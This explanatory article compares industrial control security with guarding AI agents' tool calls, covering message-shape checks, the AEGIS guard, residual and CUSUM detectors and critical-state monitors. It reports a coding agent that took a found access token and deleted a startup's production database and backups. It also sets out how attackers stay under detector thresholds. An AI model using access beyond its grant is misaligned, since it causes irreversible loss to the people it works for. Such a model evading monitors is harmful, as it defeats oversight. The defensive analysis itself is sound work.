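# Checking AI agents' actions against a model of world state: what industrial control security teaches

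## Valid commands that do harm

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes such as water treatment, power distribution and district heating. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it edit files, query databases or send requests to other machines. Both can change something in the world with a short digital message. That message can have the right format and come from a sender with the right permissions, yet still do damage because of the condition of the thing it acts on. Researchers in industrial control security have worked on this problem for about fifteen years, mostly by comparing commands and sensor readings with a model of the physical process. A newer question is whether the same method can protect the systems that AI agents act on.

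Suppose a tank has a capacity of 1,000 litres and its inlet lets in 50 litres a minute. Opening the inlet valve for five minutes adds 250 litres, which is routine if the tank contains 400 litres but spills 150 litres if it contains 900. The "open valve" command is identical in both cases. Similarly, an agent tidying a project folder might call its delete tool on an old draft. The call frees some disk space if someone has a copy elsewhere, but destroys the work if the draft is the only copy. The tank's level and the number of copies are part of the *world state*, meaning the facts about the environment that decide what an action will do, and neither appears in the command.

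Something close to the second case happened in April 2026, when a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to call volumeDelete, a command that erases a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, describes how the company's programming interface (API) had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". A mutation is a request that changes data. The API would have responded in the same way to a routine deployment job. The call also erased the backups, which were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

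Permissions also contributed to the failure. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, who had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea that it could delete volumes. A narrower token would have stopped this agent, but it would not have stopped a script authorized to delete volumes from causing the same loss. Railway eventually recovered the data and then changed the command so that a volume stays recoverable for 48 hours after a delete call, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

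### The control loop and the agent loop

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides a control system into four components. The *plant* is the physical process, here the tank with its pipes and pumps. Sensors measure the plant and report a value yₖ, such as the water level, at each time step k. A controller reads yₖ and computes a command uₖ, such as "open the valve by 10%". Actuators turn the command into movement, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. In most plants the controller is a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs one program over and over. The supervisory network sits above the controller, and operators use it to monitor the process and adjust its targets.

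An agent also works in a loop. The model receives a task and outputs a *tool call*, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before producing the next call.

| Control loop | Agent loop |
|---|---|
| Plant | Files, databases, accounts and anything else the tools can change |
| PLC | Language model |
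| Command to a pump or valve | Tool call |
| Actuator | The tool that carries out the call |
| Sensor reading | Tool result |
| Supervisory network and its operators | The user, and the software that assigns tasks and collects approvals |

The comparison between industrial controllers and AI agents is inexact in two ways. First, a PLC runs a fixed program, so a monitor can run a second copy on the same readings and raise an alarm if their outputs differ. Urbina and colleagues list this among the checks that are easy to build. A language model has no reference copy, because many different next calls may be acceptable. Second, industrial sensors report on a schedule, whereas an agent receives a tool result only after making a call, and the result covers only what that call requested.

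Urbina and colleagues also mark where an attacker can compromise the control loop. In a healthy system, the actuator's movement vₖ equals the command uₖ, and the reported reading yₖ equals the true value zₖ. An attacker in the actuator breaks the first equality, and an attacker in the sensor breaks the second. An attacker in the controller can send the wrong command while leaving both equalities intact. A misled or mistaken agent is in the same position.

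### What a message-shape check inspects

The most common defence for both industrial control systems and AI agents is a *message-shape check*, which examines the format, sender, command type and argument values of one message at a time.

Modbus, an industrial protocol that dates from 1979, validates commands using little information about the process they control. Under Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), a device checks whether it supports the function code (the number that names the operation), whether the address exists and whether the value is legal, in that order, and then executes the request. To switch on output number 173, which might drive a valve, a client sends five bytes: 05 for "write single coil", 00 AC for the address and FF 00 for "on". The only other legal value is 00 00, for "off". A write to a register, which holds a number such as a temperature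 target, may carry any value from 0 to 65,535. The specification warns that "legal" means only that a value meets these rules, because the protocol is "unaware of the significance of any particular value of any particular register". A device may also refuse a request because it is busy or unconfigured, but neither reason depends on physical conditions such as the level in a tank.

Plant owners can add stricter filters. Belden's *TOFINO XENON ModbusTCP LSM*, a module for an industrial firewall, blocks every function code and every register or coil address that is missing from an allow-list, with separate lists for separate connections. The secure version of Modbus, described in the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides*, adds certificates so that a device can authenticate the sender and detect tampering in transit. An engineer might also put fixed limits on the values.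 These measures limit what an intruder can do, but an authorised workstation can still overfill the tank, because the plant can't run unless the allow-list permits opening the inlet valve.

A *guard* intercepts an agent's tool calls and decides whether each may run. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source guard of the same name that works with 14 agent frameworks. AEGIS holds each call while it checks it in three stages. It first extracts every text string from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker can hide a payload deep inside them. It then compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories, including SQL injection (hostile database commands inside a query), path traversal (file names that lead outside the permitted folder) and references to password or key files. Finally, it checks the call against the operator's *policy*, a set of rules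 written as JSON Schemas, which are templates that specify the arguments a call must have and their types and limits. AEGIS then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending, in which case the call waits up to five minutes for a human reviewer.

Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and AEGIS blocked all of them. It also stopped six of 500 harmless calls, a *benign block rate* (the share of harmless actions that a guard stops) of 1.2%. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the second or more that a model typically takes to respond. These results make AEGIS worth having as a filter for known kinds of malicious text.

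But the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks fall into nearly the same categories as the detection patterns, so the result mostly confirms that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they were written to catch. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through. The 1.2% false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of calls. All six false alarms were ordinary database queries with an "or" in the condition, so an agent that writes many such queries would trigger false alarms far more often.

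Neither number applies to the tank or the last copy, because the attacks tested can be recognized from the text of the call. A test of state-dependent harm would need pairs of identical calls, one safe and one ruinous. A guard that reads only the call must give both the same verdict. It can stop every deletion in a folder, send every deletion to a reviewer, or let them all through. A JSON Schema can require that a file name end in ".tmp", but it can require that another copy exist only if some other component looks that up and supplies the answer.

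### Sabotage through a plant's own controls

Attackers have exploited this gap in industry at least since Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two attacks from its code. The earlier one used the plant's own protection system to attack it. Each centrifuge had three fast shut-off valves, which the plant routinely closed when a machine began to vibrate, so that staff could replace it while the rest kept running. Stuxnet closed the valves on whole groups of centrifuges at both ends of a cascade, a set of 164 linked machines, while gas kept flowing in. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* counts 330 closed valves on 110 centrifuges, with the valves on the other 54 open. Isolating one faulty machine protects a cascade, but isolating 110 while the exhaust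 valves stay shut raises the pressure in the rest. During the attack, the malware also looped a 21-second recording of normal sensor values to the legitimate control program and, through it, to the operators' screens.

The later Stuxnet attack targeted rotor speed. It raised the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. Contrary to many accounts, this version did not replay recorded readings. It suspended the normal control program, so any screen that took its figures from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. How much damage Stuxnet did remains unclear because no outsider knows how many controllers it infected.

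Unlike Stuxnet, which needed its own code inside the PLCs, the malware FrostyGoop needs only a connection and standard Modbus commands. The security company Dragos discovered it in April 2024. In *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) list three commands it uses: read registers (function code 3), write one register (6) and write several (16). They judge that attackers used it against a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, from late evening on 22 January 2024 into the next day. The attackers sent Modbus commands that made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, which caused the system to malfunction. The facility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings, and the repair took almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, also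 describes the commands as "legitimate Modbus commands".

The Lviv attack is only partly an example of valid commands doing harm. The attackers also installed older firmware on the controllers, which lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on. They sent the commands from their own machines, across a network with too little separation between its router, servers and controllers. A firewall that accepted Modbus writes only from the company's management servers should have blocked these commands. But the attackers had been inside the network for months and had stolen user credentials. The same register writes sent from one of those servers would have had both an approved source and a valid format.

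### Message, trace and world state

A grant summary from the National Science Foundation (2013) calls such actions "semantic attacks", which push a process into an unsafe state without "any obvious protocol-level red flags". Catching them means examining more than the message, such as the *trace* or the world state itself. The trace is the recorded sequence of events, such as commands and readings or tool calls and their results, and people often confuse it with the world state.

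Here mₜ is the message at time t, and sₜ is the world state when that message takes effect. A message-shape check uses only mₜ. A trace check uses the whole sequence m₁, …, mₜ, so it can catch strange timing, an unusual order or, with agents, some harmful combinations of permitted calls. A *state check* evaluates mₜ against sₜ, or against the state that mₜ would produce. No monitor has direct access to sₜ, so a state check relies on a *state model*, which consists of the monitor's own record of the state, ŝₜ, and rules for how actions change it. For the tank, the rule adds 50 litres for every minute the valve is open and subtracts any outflow, and the check compares the predicted level with 1,000 litres.

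Suppose a monitor has learned that the normal order of messages is to read the level, open the valve, wait and close it. That order is the same at 400 litres and at 900. The trace includes the level reading, but the monitor has no rule connecting it with the tank's capacity, so it passes both sequences. Urbina and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who controls a sensor, an actuator or a PLC can send false values or commands while keeping to the usual addresses and message order, including any order that a statistical model has learned. The word "stateful" adds to the confusion. *Implementation of a Stateful Network Protocol* presents a monitor that follows Modbus exchanges with state diagrams, but these track the state of the conversation between two devices, not the physical state of equipment such as the tank.

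*IPAL* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 industrial detectors and found both approaches. Some detectors learn the timing and order of messages. About two thirds work only on the state of the process, which makes them candidates for catching what the paper describes as legitimate traffic at the "wrong" time. A trace can supply the evidence for this second kind of detector. The paper's own software stores the latest value of every process variable it finds in the network traffic and issues a snapshot at regular intervals, such as every second. *Through the eye of the PLC* (Hadziosmanovic, Sommer and colleagues, 2014) added prediction, using traffic from two working water treatment plants that serve about a million people. It extracted the updates to each variable and built a model to predict that variable, so that later values could be compared with the expected ones.

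These reconstructions depend on frequent, accurate readings. Stuxnet's 21-second loop would have filled such a snapshot with false values for as long as the attack ran. With agents, missing data is likely to be the more common problem. The trace of the agent in the project folder may include the draft's name, size and date but nothing about copies, because none of the agent's calls checked for them. If a backup expired overnight or a colleague deleted the duplicate an hour ago, the trace would not show it. The guard has to query the storage system before the deletion runs to find out whether a copy still exists.

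## Predicting a physical process and testing the difference

A monitor can check directly whether a storage system holds a second copy of a file, but a water tank's monitor has only sensor readings, which are noisy and may be false. Industrial detectors therefore use recent readings and commands to predict what each sensor should report next, and raise an alarm if the actual reading is too far off. Engineers had used this method to find broken equipment for about four decades before security researchers adopted it. Attacks add a difficulty that equipment faults do not, because an attacker may know the alarm threshold and deliberately stay just below it.

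### One cycle of the detector

Take the 1,000-litre tank again, with an inlet that lets in 50 litres a minute, no outflow and one reading a minute. The detector repeats four steps:

1. It reads the current measurement yₖ and the command uₖ, for example "400 litres" and "inlet open".
2. It predicts the next measurement, ŷₖ₊₁, which here is 450 litres.
3. When the next measurement arrives, it subtracts the prediction. The difference is the *residual*, rₖ₊₁ = yₖ₊₁ − ŷₖ₊₁. A reading of 448 litres gives a residual of −2.
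4. It applies an alarm rule to the residual. Two litres could easily be ripples on the surface. If the reading is still 400 litres, the residual is −50, and the detector should raise an alarm.

The same alarm could result from a jammed valve, an intruder blocking the command, or a sensor repeating an old value.

A residual shows whether the readings agree with the commands, not whether a command is safe. If an operator opens the inlet when the tank already contains 900 litres, an accurate sensor will report 950 and then 1,000, as the model predicts, and the residual will stay at zero until the tank overflows. Preventing the overflow requires a state check against the tank's capacity, which Urbina and colleagues call a "safety check". That check needs a correct starting level, and the residual test detects when the monitor's record of the level has become wrong or the equipment is not following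 the controller's commands.

### Two ways to predict the next reading

An *autoregressive* (AR) model uses only the sensor's own history. It predicts the next reading as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last N readings:

ŷₖ₊₁ = α₀ + α₁yₖ + α₂yₖ₋₁ + … + α_N yₖ₋ₙ₊₁ (with n = N)

A fitting program finds the weights that minimize the squared errors on data from normal operation. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, the model predicts that the level will keep changing at its latest rate, so readings of 350 and then 400 litres give a prediction of 2 × 400 − 350 = 450 litres. Hadziosmanovic and colleagues used AR models like this to predict continuous variables. Fitting an AR model requires only a recording, so nobody has to explain which register belongs to which pump.

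A *linear state-space model* also uses the commands. It has two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + εₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + Duₖ + eₖ

The vector x lists the quantities that describe the plant's condition, such as levels and temperatures. Matrix A describes how these quantities change by themselves, B how commands change them, and C how they appear in the sensor readings. D describes the immediate effect of commands on the readings, and for most physical systems it is zero. The last term in each equation is random noise that averages to zero. Engineers can derive the matrices from physical laws or fit them to recorded commands and readings, which is called system identification.

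Suppose the tank's level has risen from 350 to 400 litres and the PLC commands the inlet valve to close. An intruder at the valve keeps it open, and the level reaches 450. The AR model predicted 450, so its residual is zero. The state-space model, which includes the command, predicted 400, so its residual is 50. The AR model is also off by 50 litres in normal operation, when the valve closes as commanded and the level stays at 400. To avoid an alarm at every routine closing, an operator would have to set the AR threshold above 50 litres, which would let an attacker cause larger deviations without raising an alarm.

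Sensors often measure only some of the quantities in x, so the detector has to estimate the rest. It usually cannot solve the second equation for x, because C has no inverse and the readings contain noise. *State estimation* gets around this by running the model forward from the previous estimate, x̂ₖ, and then correcting the result according to how far the sensors disagree with it:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ + L(yₖ − Cx̂ₖ)

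The matrix L sets the size of the correction. A Luenberger observer uses a fixed L and ignores noise, while a Kalman filter calculates L from the expected noise in the process and sensors. The predicted reading is then ŷₖ₊₁ = Cx̂ₖ₊₁, and the safety check can use the same state estimate, x̂ₖ₊₁.

Because the estimate depends on the readings, false readings can shift it. Power-grid operators estimate the network's phase angles, x, from measured power flows, y, using a static model, y = Cx + e. Suppose an attacker wants the operators to believe that the state has changed by c, and adds Cc to the measurements. The usual least-squares estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes (y + Cc) − C(x̂ + c) = y − Cx̂, the same as before the attack. Urbina and colleagues credit Liu, Ning and Reiter with showing that false measurements can escape these residual tests, and note that later work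 confirmed this on software the energy industry uses.

### The tank equation

For a tank, the model follows from the fact that water does not appear or vanish. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, derive it for the first stage of the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant in Singapore that researchers are allowed to attack. The volume V changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow:

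dV/dt = inflow − outflow

The volume is also the area of the base times the water height h. The area is constant, so dividing by it gives the rate at which the height changes:

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / area

Over one time step, with the flows measured as volume per step, this becomes:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (inflow(k) − outflow(k)) / area

If the 1,000-litre tank has a base of 0.5 m², 50 litres a minute raises the water by 0.1 m a minute.

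The equation resembles an AR model because the next height depends on the last one, but the flows come from the commands. At SWaT, the inlet valve and the outlet pump are each either on or off, so each flow is zero or a known constant. The area comes from the design documents. In state-space terms, x is the height, A and C are both 1, and B contains 1/area for the inflow and −1/area for the outflow.

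The detector restarts each prediction from the latest sensor reading because small errors would add up if it calculated every height from one trusted starting height and the commands alone. For example, if the model assumes that the inlet delivers 50 litres a minute but it delivers 49, the calculated volume will be 60 litres too high after an hour. An attacker can exploit these restarts by falsifying the readings a little at a time.

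### Two alarm rules

The simpler rule is a *stateless test*, which looks only at the current residual and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ:

|r| > τ

The alternative adds residuals up over time. The *CUSUM test*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score S that starts at zero:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The CUSUM test raises an alarm when its score S exceeds the threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, so the score tends to fall back towards zero under ordinary noise but grows under a persistent error larger than δ. With τ = 0.05 m and δ = 0.002 m, a sensor that is off by 0.01 m at every step never triggers the stateless test, but it adds 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008 m to the CUSUM score each time and triggers an alarm on the seventh step.

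An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can still evade both tests. Ahmed and Zhou point out that the attacker can pass the stateless test by reporting a value exactly τ away from the prediction, because the residual then equals the threshold without exceeding it. The next prediction starts from the false reading, so the attacker can add another τ, and after n steps the reported level can be nτ away from the truth. CUSUM permits one larger false step of τ + δ, which raises the score to its limit. After that, the attacker can add only δ per step, for a total of τ + nδ after n steps.

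The table shows the results for the same illustrative values, assuming a perfect model and no noise. The figures are not measurements from a plant.

| Steps | Largest undetected drift, stateless test | Largest undetected drift, CUSUM test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.052 m |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 0.054 m |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| 10 | 0.50 m | 0.07 m |

CUSUM slows the attacker but doesn't stop the drift. At these values, a drift of 0.3 m takes six steps under the stateless test and 125 under CUSUM, so CUSUM helps only if something else intervenes in the meantime, such as an operator reading a gauge or the tank reaching the end of its filling cycle. Using the same τ for both tests is a simplification. A fair comparison would set each threshold separately so that both tests produce the same number of false alarms.

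Choosing those thresholds is harder for CUSUM because each score depends on all the earlier ones. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for calculating the threshold that produces a desired false-alarm rate. The procedure approximates the sequence of scores as a Markov chain, in which the next score depends only on the present one. Urbina and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed used stateless tests. They attribute this to control theorists' preference for tests they can prove theorems about, but the difficulty of choosing CUSUM thresholds may also be part of the reason.

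### Attacks on a water-treatment testbed

Urbina and colleagues tried both rules at SWaT in their 2016 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They placed a device on the network between the PLC and the field equipment, where it could alter sensor readings sent to the PLC and commands sent to the pumps. Each stage of SWaT has a backup PLC, but it offered no protection against falsified messages.

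Their first target was the water's acidity. The PLC switches on a pump that adds hydrochloric acid when the pH rises above 7.05, and switches it off when the pH falls below 6.95. The pH responds late, so it swings well past both limits even on a normal day. In the detector's rough linear model, the pH starts falling 35 time steps after the pump turns on and starts rising 20 steps after it turns off, changing by 0.1 per step in both cases. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes, the pipes and some of the sensors.

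In one attack, the researchers sent a falsely high pH reading, which kept the acid pump running, and both tests detected the attack. In another, they attacked the pump itself, so that it stayed on when commanded to turn off but reported that it was off. Only the CUSUM test raised an alarm. Presumably, the pH differed too little from its predicted value at any one step to trigger the stateless test, but the error continued in the same direction until the CUSUM score crossed its threshold. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because each test had its own threshold, set for a false-alarm probability of 1%, according to *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, a conference paper by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues on the same experiments.

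### Why a perfect detection rate proved little

The CUSUM detector also caught several random attacks, giving it a detection rate of 100%. Urbina and colleagues argue that this number is misleading. Recordings of real attacks on plants are scarce, so researchers have to invent attacks, and many earlier papers simply replaced sensor readings with random values. Detecting those shows that the method still finds broken sensors, which engineers already knew it could do. An attacker who knows the detector will keep the attack below whatever threshold the operator sets, so the detection rate against that attacker is always 0%.

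Hadziosmanovic and colleagues had already avoided detection rates for a related reason, and focused on how accurately their models followed the real process. That measures the potential for false alarms, but a detector that never raises an alarm would score perfectly on it. Many papers on power grids and control theory instead cover attacks that escape detection and leave out false alarms, even though a detector could catch every attack by raising an alarm at every step.

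The NIST report proposes to measure two quantities together: the worst damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm, and the expected time between false alarms. An evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a measure of damage, such as the gap between the true and the reported water level.
2. Choose a range of thresholds.
3. For each threshold, construct the attack that does the most damage within a fixed period while keeping the residual or the CUSUM score within the limit.
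4. For each threshold, run the detector on data without attacks and divide the duration by the number of alarms.
5. Plot damage against time between false alarms, and prefer the detector with less damage at the same alarm frequency.

The third step needs a fixed period because, as in the table above, an attacker with unlimited time could cause unlimited drift. Urbina and colleagues handle this in the conference paper by measuring damage per unit of time.

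Time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% means about 86 false alarms a day if the detector decides once a second, but only one or two if it decides once a minute. A CUSUM test makes the rate even less clear, since it can wait for more readings before committing itself. (Low rates can also mislead when attacks are rare.)

The metric assumes that the attacker must avoid every alarm, but *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes "hidden" attacks that don't. Operators expect some false alarms, so an attacker can trigger alarms as long as they come no more often than usual. Such attacks can push a system arbitrarily far from its proper state unless the plant has another way to detect them. An attacker may also not care about being caught, a possibility that Urbina and colleagues leave to future work. Detection doesn't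 help if a tank can overflow before anyone responds. Detection rates on fixed attacks are still useful for accidents, because nobody adjusts an accidental fault to evade the detector.

### How much an undetected attacker could spill

Urbina and colleagues applied the new metric to a SWaT tank. The PLC starts filling the tank when the water is at 0.5 m and closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 m. The tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker who makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one will therefore cause an overflow if the gap reaches 0.3 m by the time the sensor reports 0.8 m.

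A crude version of this attack is easy to catch. When the researchers instantly changed the reading from 0.5 m to 0.1 m, the residual jumped far above the threshold. They then ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each and counted false alarms during eight hours of normal operation. Under the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was very low, which produced many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

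This is good evidence that CUSUM is the better test for this tank, because the difference between the two was large and the tank equation is accurate. The figure of 170 minutes is much less certain, because it implies only about three false alarms in eight hours, and one more or one fewer would change the average considerably. Eight hours is also too short to show much about how the plant behaves in another month. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the residuals of five newer detectors on a longer SWaT recording, using a threshold that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. In the later test data, that threshold flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings for four of the detectors, all of which learn their models from data. For the fifth, GeCo, which derives process models automatically from normal operation, it flagged 1.3%. The plant's normal behaviour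 had changed between the two periods, and the effect on false alarms depended heavily on the model.

The acidity test gave a less reassuring result once the attacker adapted. A linear model had seemed good enough against attackers who did not. In the conference version, Urbina and colleagues fitted more elaborate models to the pH process, used each in a CUSUM detector, and let an attacker with full knowledge of the detector attack each one for about four minutes. Even with a linear model much more detailed than the rough one in the first experiment, the attacker brought the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely.

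### Traffic from a utility and a simulated power grid

A testbed cannot show how a detector performs in a utility as large and disorderly as a real one, so Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a large US water facility. The traffic came from 108 Modbus devices: a central master, a gateway to outside networks and 106 PLCs, some with more than a thousand registers. Of the signals the researchers extracted, 91.5% never changed, 5.3% switched between a few discrete values and 3.2% varied continuously. The prediction models were for the continuous signals. Without help from the utility's engineers, the researchers could not tell which commands affected which readings, so they had to use autoregressive (AR) models.

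The researchers could not attack a plant that supplied real customers, so they inserted false readings into the recording. Over ten-minute attacks, CUSUM again limited the attacker to smaller deviations than the stateless test did at the same false alarm rate. The improvement came from the mechanism in the table, in which the attacker can add almost no further error without raising an alarm once the score reaches its limit. Because a recording cannot react, this experiment measures how far a reported value could drift, but not how the pumps and tanks would have responded.

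The researchers also improved the AR models by using correlations between signals. They found 4,310 pairs of signals at the facility with a statistically significant correlation, then fitted a model to one signal and its closest match, which had a correlation of 0.9996. An attacker who could falsify only one of the two achieved a smaller drift than against a model of that signal alone. An attacker who controlled both would avoid this limit, so the second signal helps most when it comes from a different PLC.

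Urbina and colleagues compared AR and state-space models by simulating a power grid whose controllers are meant to keep the frequency at 60 Hz as demand varies. A deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can be dangerous. With an AR model and CUSUM, an attacker could falsify the frequency readings and drive the grid into an unsafe state without raising an alarm. A state-space model reduced the worst undetected deviation by about a factor of ten, because the false readings also had to be consistent with the controller's genuine commands. Only the state-space model combined with CUSUM kept the frequency within 0.5 Hz of its target.

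The factor of ten may not carry over to a real grid. In a simulation, the detector's model is a simplified copy of another model, so it may fit the simulation better than it would fit real equipment. The researchers also warn that false alarms in a simulation are not representative. The two versions of the study describe the experiment differently, as an attack on sensors in the NIST report and on actuators in the conference paper, but the state-space model ranks first in both.

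In the simulation, an attacker who had taken over the actuators could hold the frequency far from 60 Hz if the controller was *proportional*, meaning that it responded only to the current error. A *proportional-integral* controller also responds to the sum of past errors, so its correction grows for as long as the deviation lasts. Given those growing commands, the state-space model predicts that the frequency will return to normal, and the attacker has to let it return to remain undetected. The frequency could still deviate widely for a short time, which may be enough to damage a generator, and many proportional-integral controllers working in parallel can make a grid unstable.

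### The cost of a good model

A detector with a good model limits an attacker more, but building such a model is harder than the tank equation suggests. In *Departure-Based Intrusion Detection*, Aoudi (2019) objects that most industrial processes are complicated and poorly documented, so modelling one, "if at all possible", requires extensive work from people who know the plant. The model then applies only to that plant. Aoudi also argues that predicting the next reading is harder than the problem the detector needs to solve, and that noise makes the predictions unreliable. Aoudi's alternative, PASAD, learns the usual dynamics of a sensor's readings and measures how far the current readings depart from them, without forecasting.

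This avoids most of the modelling work but gives up the main advantage of the state-space model, because PASAD uses sensor readings and no commands. In the blocked valve example, the level rises at an ordinary rate, and only the command shows that it should have stopped rising. A method based on the usual filling cycle might detect the problem, but only later, once the level goes higher than normal.

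Language models may now be reducing the work of writing residuals. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave an AI agent a short description of a water distribution network and a year of normal data, and asked it to write the residuals. The agent proposed relations such as "a pump that is off has no flow" and "the change in a tank's level equals what flows in minus what flows out". Software tools fitted the unknown constants, such as the area of a tank, on one part of the data and reported how often each relation failed on another part, and the agent then revised its list. With Claude Opus 5.5, a session took a little over three minutes on average and produced about twenty formulas that an engineer can read. The finished detector does not use the language model, so it is fast and always gives the same answer to the same data.

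Testing against data was essential. When the agent had to write its formulas from the description alone, its F1 score, which combines the share of attack time detected with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.878 to about 0.60. When it had the data but only one sentence of description and anonymous signal names, the score fell only to about 0.86, because the agent worked out from the data which signals were pumps and which pressures belonged to them. This weakens the objection about cost, at least for water networks, whose textbook physics will be in any large language model's training data, but the method still needs a long record of normal operation.

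The detection score is also based on attacks that competition organisers had designed in advance, so the NIST objection applies. Several attacks replayed or shifted sensor readings to hide the tampering, which makes them harder to detect than random values, but none was designed in response to these particular formulas. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would have to forge every reading in each relation that the attack disturbs, and that the relations overlap enough to make this difficult. They did not measure how much damage such an attacker could do.

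## Checking commands against forbidden states and orders

A residual test won't stop an operator from overfilling a tank, because the water rises just as the model predicts. To prevent this, engineers can list the states that the plant must never enter, and a monitor can compare each command or each new state with the list. Engineers can also list *invariants*, conditions that must hold in every acceptable state, such as "the inlet is closed whenever the tank is full."

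Many of these rules concern things with only a few possible values, such as a valve that is open or closed. Software often has states like this too, such as whether an order is unpaid, paid or refunded, or whether a file has another copy. Rules about valves therefore carry over to an agent's tool calls more directly than an equation for the water level does.

### Critical states

Carcano (2013), in *Advanced security aspects on Industrial Control Network*, describes a steam pipe with a valve at each end, each controlled by its own PLC. An attacker sends one command to open the inlet fully and another to close the outlet. Both are legal Modbus writes, but together they can burst the pipe. If engineers decide that an outlet less than 20% open is dangerous when the inlet is more than 70% open, they can write the *critical state* as a rule:

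inlet > 70 and outlet < 20 → alert

Carcano's monitor reads the traffic between the PLCs and the computers that supervise them. Its state model is a copy of every PLC's registers. After pairing a request with the PLC's response, the monitor updates the copy and checks it against the rules. It also queries the PLCs itself, for example every five seconds, in case it missed a message. If the copy matches a rule, the monitor raises an alert and stores the commands that led to the match so staff can tell an attack from a fault.

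One rule covers every route to the same dangerous state, including attacks nobody has seen before. But *Exploiting the Temporal Behavior of State Transitions for Intrusion Detection in ICS/SCADA* (Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre, 2022) points out that the method can't detect damage that involves no listed state. The method also fails when the copy no longer matches the plant. Carcano tested this with 15 days of laboratory traffic that included simulated attacks and bursts of heavy network use. Each day, false alarms were less than 0.4% of the expected number of alerts, and missed alerts were less than 0.1%. All the attacks aimed at critical states, so these figures measure how well the copy kept up with the plant, not how many real dangers the rules covered. More frequent queries would keep the copy more accurate but put more load on the PLCs.

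A monitor that waits for the PLC's response raises its alert after the command has gone through. There may still be time to reopen the outlet of a steam pipe, but it is too late to save the last copy of a deleted file. *Critical State-Based Filtering System for Securing SCADA Network Protocols* describes a filter that applies the same kind of analysis and targets commands that are harmless on their own but disruptive in particular operating states.

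### Distance and time remaining

Carcano also tries to warn before the plant reaches a critical state, by measuring its distance from that state. The simplest measure adds up the differences between the current values and the critical ones. In a simplified nuclear reactor, for instance, one critical state is a water temperature above 120 degrees with a cooling pump below 40 revolutions per second. At 100 degrees and 45 revolutions, the distance is 20 + 5 = 25. This number is hard to interpret because it adds degrees to revolutions, and 115 degrees with 60 revolutions would also give 25.

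The monitor records how close the plant comes to each critical state in normal operation and treats anything closer as unusual. Suppose a temperature above 100 degrees is critical when a drain valve is closed. If the highest temperature recorded with the valve closed is 81 degrees, the threshold is 19, and a later reading of 85 would be suspicious. On/off values need separate treatment because a single command can change them. If the valve is open and the temperature is 500 degrees, closing the valve puts the plant in the critical state.

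Urbina and colleagues object that this method leaves out how fast the plant can move. A power grid can cover the distance to a critical state almost immediately, while a chemical process that grows bacteria can take days. The SWaT tank, which overflows at 1.1 m, makes the problem concrete. Suppose the level is 0.95 m and the water is rising by 0.0005 m per second. The distance is 0.15 m, and the time remaining is:

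(1.1 − 0.95) / 0.0005 = 300 seconds

If the water rises ten times as fast, the distance is still 0.15 m but only 30 seconds remain.

A look-ahead check compares the time remaining with the time needed to intervene. Say the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. The monitor must order the valve to close while at least 30 seconds remain, which means acting by the time the water reaches 1.085 m at the slower rate, or 0.95 m at the faster rate. No single alarm level works well for both, because an alarm at 1.085 m would come far too late for the fast tank, and one at 0.95 m would come four and a half minutes earlier than the slow tank needs.

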